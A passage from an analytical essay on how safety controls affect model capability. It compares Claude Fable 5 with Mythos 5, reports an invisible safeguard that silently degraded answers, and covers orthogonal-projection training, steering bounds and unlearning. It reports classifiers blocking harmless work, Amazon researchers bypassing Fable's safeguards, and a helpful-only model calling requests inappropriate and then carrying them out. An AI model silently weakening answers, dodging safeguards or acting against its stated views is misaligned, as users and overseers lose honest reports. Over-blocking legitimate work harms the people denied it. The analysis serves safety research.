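| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Fable scored 0.3 points below Mythos, keeping nearly all of Mythos's 11-point lead over Opus. Fallbacks to Opus would fully explain the gap if they occurred in about 3 percent of Fable's trials and those trials scored like average Opus trials. Chance could also explain it.

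The loss on Terminal-Bench is larger, and here Anthropic also reports how often Fable fell back. Each product attempted 89 tasks five times, for a total of 445 trials, and 20.9 percent of Fable's trials (about 93) switched to Opus partway through. If the other trials scored like average Mythos trials and the switched ones like average Opus trials, Fable's score would be

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9

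It actually scored 84.3, which is 2.6 points lower, or about 12 more failed trials than expected.

The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard, but that alone wouldn't explain the gap, because only the difference between the two models' scores on those tasks matters. If both models scored 20 points lower on them, the expected score would still be 86.9. To account for the whole 3.7-point drop, Mythos would have to outscore Opus, the fallback, by about 18 points on the flagged trials, compared with its 5.3-point lead on all trials. A lead that large is plausible, because the classifiers are meant to detect cybersecurity work, and Mythos is far ahead of Opus on some cybersecurity tests.

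The handover may also hurt performance, because Opus takes over another model's files and plan partway through a task and might have done better starting from scratch. Or it might benefit from a good start. Running Opus from the beginning on the flagged tasks would show which effect is larger.

The gap could also be due to chance. If every trial is treated as independent, the standard error of the 2.6-point gap is about 2.1 points, and a gap of at least 2.6 points in either direction would occur by chance a little more than one time in five. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because all three systems worked on the same 89 tasks. Still, 12 trials are too few to support a strong conclusion.

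### Who loses performance

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. The figure came from early data, but it is consistent with the benchmark results.

Like an overall MMLU score, though, this average can hide a concentrated loss. If one user in 20 is a security researcher who loses 20 points in every session, the average loss is only 1 point.

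Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity results for Fable. The classifiers triggered so consistently on these tests that Anthropic considers Fable's performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward turning a software flaw into a working attack, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. In biology and chemistry, most requests fell back to Opus 4.8 at launch. The gap between Mythos and Opus is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much capability Fable users lost in these fields.

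| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing working attacks on Firefox flaws | 88.4 | 8.8 |
| ExploitBench | 78 | 40 |
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software | 83.8 | 78.1 |
| Working out what a biological molecule does from its structure | 87.2 | 79.0 |
| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7 | 59.6 |
| Biology data problems that human experts could not solve | 46.1 | 40.0 |
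| Organic chemistry | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Analyzing gene activity in single cells | 59.3 | 58.2 |

The loss ranges from about 1 to 8 points in biology and chemistry and is almost 80 points on the Firefox test. Most of the Firefox loss is intended, because the safeguard is there to stop strangers from writing attacks on browsers. Any loss in the model's ability to help a biologist correct a protocol is an unintended side effect.

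Some work is restricted only because it resembles hacking. In ProgramBench, a model gets a finished program without its source code and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Mythos scored 84 to 93 percent, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Opus scored 79 to 88 percent. Anthropic gives no result for Fable because the task falls into a category that its cybersecurity classifiers block. Fable's published scores therefore omit a programming task on which it would probably have scored about 5 points lower than Mythos.

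The dual-use problem also arises in biology. Anthropic tested whether Mythos could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of the outer shell of a virus commonly used to deliver gene therapies. This skill could help researchers develop treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. As with filtering training text, a more accurate safeguard can't separate the two uses, because both users may send the same request. Anthropic therefore planned to distinguish between users, by offering selected researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

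### False alarms and the safety margin

Anthropic made the classifiers stricter than it wanted them in the long run. Its product head Dianne Penn called this "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, and accepted that Opus would handle some legitimate science and security work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad, but still judged Fable the best model available.

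Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the approach as a "safety margin". The company sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. In an invented example, 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. A moderate setting catches 9 of them and blocks 100 harmless requests, while a strict setting catches all 10 and blocks 400 harmless ones. Whether stopping one more harmful request is worth blocking 300 more harmless ones depends on how much damage the harmful request could do and how much worse Opus is at handling those 300.

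Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both products. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

Fable returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The scores in the June system card predate this change, so Fable's loss on ordinary programming may have been larger in July than the 0.3 points measured on SWE-bench Pro.

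Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Falling back to Opus on these requests therefore takes little away from users, but it also withholds little from attackers. The safeguard mainly reduces performance on related coding requests that Fable would have handled better than Opus.

### The invisible safeguard

Fable's original safeguard against work on leading AI models worked quite differently. Anthropic has since replaced the paragraph describing it, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) preserved the text. When the system detected a request about, for instance, designing AI chips or building the software to train a large model, Fable would still answer, but less effectively and without notifying the user. Anthropic listed three methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, and fine-tuning a small set of weights.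 It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Anthropic didn't say in that paragraph how much worse the answers would be.

Anthropic tried to reduce one ability by changing how the model itself ran. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model's output. The launched version didn't increase those signs of distress. Failures on the targeted tasks aren't collateral damage in the usual sense, because the aim was to make the model worse at them. But they do suggest that making a model slightly less useful while keeping its reasoning coherent is harder than sending the request to a weaker model that already works.

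Anthropic introduced the restriction because it worried about speeding up AI development, and in particular about helping other developers build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

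Critics began protesting within hours of the launch. They included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow.

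The small share of traffic did not reassure everyone. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that few users would notice a difference, but it focuses on people who study and spread AI outside the leading companies and argues that AI's continued safety depends on them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a similar worry about academic research.

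Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, tells Claude to make it clear when it is not helping as well as it can. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly worked against that instruction without any change to the document. It adds that a company could use the same technique to make an honest model less honest on one topic, or for one group of users, and that outsiders would struggle to find out. Forethought recommends that companies pledge not to use hidden interventions of this kind and publish standards for the whole system, not just the model.

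Howard's objection is about who should have access to a powerful model, and better measurements can't settle that. The objection to secrecy is stronger, and it directly concerns how capability is measured. A tester who gave Fable AI-development tasks would have recorded low scores without knowing that a safeguard had caused them. Users would have had the same problem, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake. With a visible fallback, they at least know when to try another model.

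By June 11, Anthropic had apologized for the secrecy, calling it "the wrong tradeoff," and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison and others wanted it to drop. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so the visible version may affect more harmless requests than the hidden one did.

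### The comparison Anthropic did not make

Comparing Fable with Mythos shows how much the safeguards around the model lower scores, but not how much training the model to avoid causing harm lowers them, because both products went through that training. If that training had lowered every score by 2 points, Mythos and Fable would both have lost those points and the difference would be the same.

For some of its tests on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, with the training against causing harm removed, so that refusals wouldn't hide dangerous abilities. Comparing this version with the final Mythos 5 could have helped show how that training affected general capability. Anthropic states in a footnote that it did not directly compare their performance, but expects their abilities relevant to risk to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable,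 but Anthropic has not reported scores that would measure the training's effect on capability.

Anthropic compared how the two versions behave, using about 1,450 simulated investigations of each. The helpful-only version was still very unlikely to take harmful actions on its own initiative. One of the largest changes was that its actions were less consistent with its stated views. It would write that a request was inappropriate and then carry it out. These results don't show whether it was better at mathematics or programming.

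Running the same benchmarks on both versions would help, but the helpful-only version came from an earlier stage of training, so later improvements in the final model could hide a loss of capability. A better test would continue training the same model with and without the harmlessness examples, keeping everything else the same. The helpful-only version also sometimes considered refusing, so it may have kept some effects of the training that Anthropic meant to remove.

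### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic continued to release models in pairs, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September pair describes the same basic design, with identical weights and stricter safeguards on Fable.

The main change in Fable 5.1 was that anyone could use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5 blocked this as an ambiguous use, although programmers need to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but blocks requests more often than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was better at hacking. The biology safeguards stayed the same as in Fable 5.

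Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities without giving customers direct access to the model. Its product Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. A business customer can benefit from the stronger model for this one defensive task, but an independent researcher with a different legitimate use still has to apply for access or accept Fable's restrictions.

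## What makes control separable from competence

Anthropic restricted Fable 5 without changing its weights, whereas lobotomists cut fibers that many abilities depended on. Comparing the nine cases suggests five conditions under which a targeted edit tends to reduce general capability only slightly, though each has a clear exception. A short calculation shows how an edit can avoid harming an ability, and why this fails when the desired change and the ability lie in nearly the same direction.

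### The nine cases side by side

| Case | What changed | How selective | When it acts | Reversible? | Main loss | Test that found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal lobotomy and related surgery | Frontal cortex or the fibers linking it to other areas | Not very | Always | No | Planning and initiative | Porteus mazes, doctors' observations |
| Amygdala and hypothalamus surgery | A small region deep in the brain | Fairly, but the region loses all its functions | Always | No, except with stimulation | New memories, when damage reached the hippocampus | A separate memory test |
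| Drugs for aggression | Receptors throughout the brain | Varies by drug | While the drug is in the body | Usually | Memory and attention in Alzheimer's patients, mating in rats | Repeated cognitive tests, encounters with females |
| Preference training in chat models | Potentially every weight | Not very | Always | Yes, with a saved copy | Reading, translation, calibration, answers to some harmless requests | SQuADv2, translation tests, confidence checks |
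| Refusal training in reasoning models | All the weights, or a small correction to them | Varies by method | Always | Yes, with a saved copy | Mathematics and science | AIME24, GPQA, MATH500 |
| Unlearning with RMU | Weights in three layers | By subject, with spillover | Always | Yes, even by further training | Virology and computer security | MMLU scores for single subjects |
| Steering | Activations | Varies by method | On every token, or only past a threshold | Yes, at once | Knowledge, mathematics, relevance | MMLU, GSM8K, AI judges |
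| Removable domains | Training text, or which weights learn from it | By subject | Always, or per user with modules | With modules or further training | Neighboring subjects | Loss on text about those subjects |
| Claude Fable 5 | The system around the model | By subject | When a classifier triggers | Yes | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Comparison with Mythos 5 |

In most rows, the loss appeared on a different test from the one first used to judge the edit. The losses can't be ranked by size because the tests and scales have little in common. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers between papers when the methods differed too much.

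The cases also differ in several ways at once. Fable 5's safeguards are reversible, sit outside the model and act only on certain requests, so its small loss on general benchmarks can't be attributed to any one of these features. A reversible edit can still reduce capability substantially while it is active. A developer can switch steering off instantly, but one version lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points while it was on.

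### The mathematics of interference

Let d be the list of changes that an edit makes to a model's weights. Let the capability loss be a measure of the model's errors on tasks the edit wasn't meant to touch. For a small edit, the capability loss changes by about

g·d + ½ d·Hd

Here g is the gradient of the capability loss, and H is the loss's curvature, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The first term is proportional to the size of the edit and can be negative, in which case it lowers the loss. The second term grows with the square of the size, so doubling the edit quadruples this term.

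Suppose a model has only two weights, with g = (1, 0) and H = 2I, where I is the identity matrix. The formula then becomes d₁ + d₁² + d₂². The wanted behavior improves fastest along a direction b, and the developer needs b·d to equal 0.5. The plain edit moves the weights along b. The orthogonal edit stays at a right angle to g, so it changes only the second weight.

| Behavior direction b | Angle to g | Plain edit | Cost | Orthogonal edit | Cost |
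|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 53° | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.55 | (0, 0.625) | 0.39 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 16° | (0.48, 0.14) | 0.73 | (0, 1.79) | 3.19 |

For the first behavior, the orthogonal edit is longer than the plain one but reduces capability less. For the second, changing the second weight barely affects the behavior, so the developer has to change that weight a lot, and the curvature term becomes very large. Orthogonality therefore helps only when the two directions differ by more than about 39 degrees in this example. Even the best possible edit for the second behavior reduces capability by 0.71, hardly less than the plain one.

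The threshold depends on how large a gain the developer requires, because a small edit can use a direction that would severely damage capability in a large one. If the required gain were 0.05, the orthogonal edit for the second behavior would reduce capability by about 0.03 and the plain edit by about 0.05.

Young's theory of the alignment tax describes the same geometry with the size of the edit held fixed. An orthogonal push achieves 80 percent of the full gain for the first behavior and 28 percent for the second. To achieve the full gain, the push has to be 1.25 times as long for the first and 3.6 times as long for the second, and the extra length reduces capability through the curvature term.

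In real networks, curvature varies by direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, estimated the curvature associated with safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of it. If general abilities have a similar structure, a developer could make a fairly large edit along one of the flatter directions with little loss of capability.

The gradient can also be a poor guide. If training had already minimized the capability loss, g would be zero and only the curvature term would remain, so keeping the edit orthogonal to g would not protect capability.

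### Projecting safety training away from capability

In February 2026 Sun and colleagues turned the orthogonal edit into a training method, OGPSA:

1. Choose a few abilities to protect and collect 100 to 200 examples of each. Sun and colleagues used helpful answers and truthful answers.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set, and convert these gradients into directions u₁ and u₂ that are at right angles to each other.
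3. Compute the safety gradient s, and subtract the parts of it that lie along the protected directions: s − (s·u₁)u₁ − (s·u₂)u₂.
4. Update the weights using what is left. Recompute u₁ and u₂ every few steps, because they change as the weights do.

Sun and colleagues prove that this step improves safety fastest among all steps of the same small size that leave the protected losses unchanged to first order. The proof covers only the chosen examples and does not account for curvature.

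The method was tested on two chat models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 8 billion. Each model first learned to imitate safe answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Qwen2.5, original | Ordinary safety training | With projection | Llama 3.1, original | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
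|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

Projection restored nearly all of the instruction-following ability that Qwen had lost and 60 percent of what Llama had lost. But Llama's safety score on WildChat fell by almost 14 points, and Qwen's MMLU score was lower than after ordinary safety training.

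Sun and colleagues report that the average gain rose from 34.0 to 42.7 percent in Qwen and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent in Llama. This gain is the mean percentage change across ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement in Qwen, where accuracy on the test rose from 0.5 to 3.0 percent, and for more than the whole improvement in Llama. The IFEval results are better evidence that the method works.

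The choice of protected examples affects which abilities a model keeps. In a smaller experiment on Qwen, ordinary training on answer pairs lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.3 to 1.6. The score was 1.9 when only helpfulness was protected and 3.2 when only truthfulness was protected. As with retain sets in unlearning, the model may lose an ability that the developer leaves out of the protected examples.

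Sun and colleagues also tried computing the protected directions only once, at the start. The SimpleQA score fell to 1.5, as if there had been no protection, though the MMLU score rose. Springer and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They studied the reverse problem, in which harmless further training weakens a model's safety, and proved that training can start at a right angle to the sensitive directions and still curve into them. Under their conditions, the drift grows at least with the square of training time and the damage with the square of the drift, so doubling the time early in training multiplies the guaranteed minimum damage by 16.

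Springer and colleagues' proof that this degradation is inevitable assumes that the curvature bends training toward the sensitive directions. They didn't measure that bending in real models because the calculation required too much compute. Their argument is a good reason to keep updating the set of protected directions, but it is only weak evidence that projection must fail.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for reinforcement learning. It keeps safety updates out of the directions that general tasks use. Young cites its capability losses as under 1 percent on most benchmarks and up to 2.67 percent in mathematics and programming.

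### How steering strength affects alignment and helpfulness

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved what happens under certain assumptions as a developer steers harder. They define alignment as the probability of a well-behaved answer minus the probability of a badly behaved one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of answering a question correctly. At steering strength r,

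alignment ≥ tanh(k × r + artanh(A₀))

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × a × (1 + c²r²/2))

A₀ and P₀ are the values without steering. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line through the middle of its range and levels off at 1, and artanh is its inverse. The number k reflects how well steering separates good answers from bad ones, and c reflects how much it disturbs unrelated answers. The number a, between 0 and 1, allows for slack in the second bound.

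The table works through an invented case with A₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.9, k = c = 0.5 and a = 1.

| Strength r | Alignment, at least | Helpfulness, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The first two units of steering strength improve alignment greatly and lower the upper limit on helpfulness by only 4 points. After that, steering harder brings less and less benefit, while the limit keeps falling.

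Helpfulness falls with the square of the steering strength because steering acts like random noise on unrelated questions. Suppose steering raises one wrong answer's score by 1 relative to the correct answer's and lowers another's by 1. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential, so the first wrong answer becomes 2.72 times as likely relative to the correct one, and the second 0.37 times as likely. The average of these factors is 1.54, so wrong answers gain overall. With changes of 0.1, the average is only 1.005, which is why weak steering does little harm.

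The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- The change in the model's final layer is proportional to the steering strength.
- That change cleanly separates well-behaved answers from badly behaved ones.
- On unrelated questions, the change is random with respect to the likeliest answers.

Even then, the bound on helpfulness holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers considered. For ten answers, that probability is 80 percent.

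Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model away from harmful and racist answers and the chat model toward them. In each case, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the behavior and reduced helpfulness only moderately. Performance on programming problems was highest near zero strength. The curves had roughly the predicted shape, but fitting them took values of k from 0.5 to 3, while direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4. The theorem therefore predicts the shape of the trade-off better than its size.

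The theorem's weakest assumption is that side effects behave like random noise. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that side effects may arise because concepts inside a model are entangled, so that steering one alters others. Such side effects would follow a pattern. The assumption also requires steering to affect every question, so the theorem doesn't apply to a method that leaves ordinary text unaffected.

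Wolf and colleagues suggest that further training may preserve helpfulness better than steering, because its many small changes needn't add up to noise on other tasks. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that every way of changing a model's behavior makes it less helpful.

### Conditions that make an edit cheaper

Keeping the edit small is the condition with the clearest mathematical support, since both terms of the interference formula shrink as d shrinks. But an edit that takes little effort isn't necessarily small. Training on only ten refusal examples made one reasoning model decline about half of a set of harmless prompts that looked harmful. A small edit may also be too weak to produce the intended behavior. In the steering example, a model that almost always misbehaves (A₀ = −0.99) needs a strength of 5.3 to behave well even half the time, and at that strength the ceiling on helpfulness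 has fallen to 0.67.

Edits also tend to do less damage when the target shares little structure with the abilities to be kept. The best evidence is an experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, in which separating biology from other subjects cut the damage from two unlearning methods about fourfold. One exception was a model that received separation training for only the last 20 percent of its steps, which did about as well under RMU as the most separated models. Little overlap also doesn't guarantee that an edit will be harmless. In two small models, Zhu and colleagues found that the directions for reasoning and refusal were almost at right angles, yet crude refusal training lowered a larger reasoning model's score by 31 points.

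An edit that acts only when needed has a d of zero on ordinary requests, so both terms vanish there. Activation capping and Fable 5's classifiers come close to this. In practice, though, some capability is still lost on harmless requests that trigger the edit. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports Anthropic's warning that Fable's precautions could hinder performance inappropriately. A stronger counterexample is A-PSR, which adjusts the steering strength for each token and still had larger side effects than a well-written instruction. When Yang and colleagues also tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering often kept its effect on the target, but answers tended to lose more relevance and fluency than in English.

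An edit can change a model less when the training examples are already close to the model's own output. Having one reasoning model rewrite its refusal examples prevented 77 percent of the capability loss caused by the original text. LoRA largely preserved reasoning in other models without any rewriting, so this step isn't always necessary. Training on a model's own output also doesn't always prevent large losses. With OPSA, which trains a model on its own newly generated answers, the smallest model still lost almost 12 points on MATH500.

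Planning the separation before training is the only one of these conditions that changes g and H. Filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining text barely affected MMLU, and the removal withstood extensive further training. Strict separation inside a network can make training less efficient. Even before anything was removed, one fully separated model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the compute. The developer also has to know in advance which subjects will need removing, and the approach can't be applied to a model that already exists.

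The conditions overlap a good deal, because sharing little structure, acting only when needed and using familiar examples are mostly ways of changing the model less on the tasks people want to keep. A developer can measure that change by comparing the model's answers to ordinary questions before and after the edit. Changed answers aren't always worse, but they are the ones to check for lost capability.

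### Where brains and models part

In brain surgery, the risk to other abilities depends largely on their physical distance from the surgical site. The patient H.M. lost the ability to form new memories because Scoville removed tissue beyond the amygdala, in the hippocampus. In a language model, the risk depends on the angle between internal directions, and two unrelated abilities can use the same neurons without much interference. Developers can estimate these angles, but an angle measured at one layer has poorly predicted the side effects of steering.

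A developer can also compute how a proposed edit would affect a model's answers to thousands of questions, and remove the part that would reduce performance before applying the edit. OGPSA does this at every training step. A surgeon can stimulate tissue before destroying it, but cannot similarly calculate how the operation would affect the patient's ability to hold a job or manage money.

The timing of tests matters more after brain surgery than after a model edit. A brain keeps changing after surgery as swelling goes down, healthy areas compensate or the disease progresses, so a test in the first month can be a poor guide to the next ten years. A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so if a developer tests the right abilities on the day of the edit, the results will still describe that model a year later.

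### The case for an unavoidable cost and the case against it

The best argument that some loss of capability is unavoidable is that harmful and legitimate tasks can require the same skills. Young gives the example of persuasive writing, where a writer has to work out what readers believe, choose an emotional framing and anticipate objections, just as a manipulator does. Young expects this kind of overlap to persist however large the model is, both here and in advanced chemistry. The second behavior in the worked example shows the same problem on a small scale, because no choice of direction brings its capability loss below 0.71.

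This argument is strong when the developer wants to remove a skill, but weaker when the aim is to control how people use it, because a model can keep its knowledge of persuasion and still decline to write a scam. Controlling use fails when a harmful request and a harmless one look the same, as they can in research on viruses for gene therapy.

Young also applies the idea of overlap to refusal training, suggesting that reasoning suffers because models use some of the same internal mechanisms to reason and to decide whether to comply. But this probably doesn't explain most of the loss, since results from 2025 show that LoRA taught other reasoning models the same refusals with little loss of reasoning ability.

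The argument that behavioral edits need not reduce capability rests mainly on examples. One small reasoning model learned to refuse through a version of LoRA, trained on examples in the model's own words, and its average reasoning score rose slightly. An edit can even improve capability. If the behavior direction in the worked example were (−0.6, 0.8), the plain edit would lower the capability loss by 0.05. Young's theory also allows for this, since improving an ability can improve safety when the two directions are aligned.

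These examples are limited because they show no loss only on the tests someone ran. The reasoning result comes from four benchmarks, while E.V.R. passed a much wider range of tests and still couldn't manage his life. A few good scores can't rule out a loss elsewhere, but they do refute the idea that every edit causes a large general decline.

If crowding inside the network causes much of the loss in capability, the loss should shrink as models grow. Sun and colleagues' results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 are mixed. After ordinary training on pairs of answers, IFEval scores fell by 6.5 points in the model with 0.5 billion weights, 2.2 points at 3 billion and 1.1 points at 7 billion. After training to imitate safe answers, they fell by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points. Young's theory predicts the first pattern for incidental overlap, but not the second, and all three models are tiny by 2026 standards.
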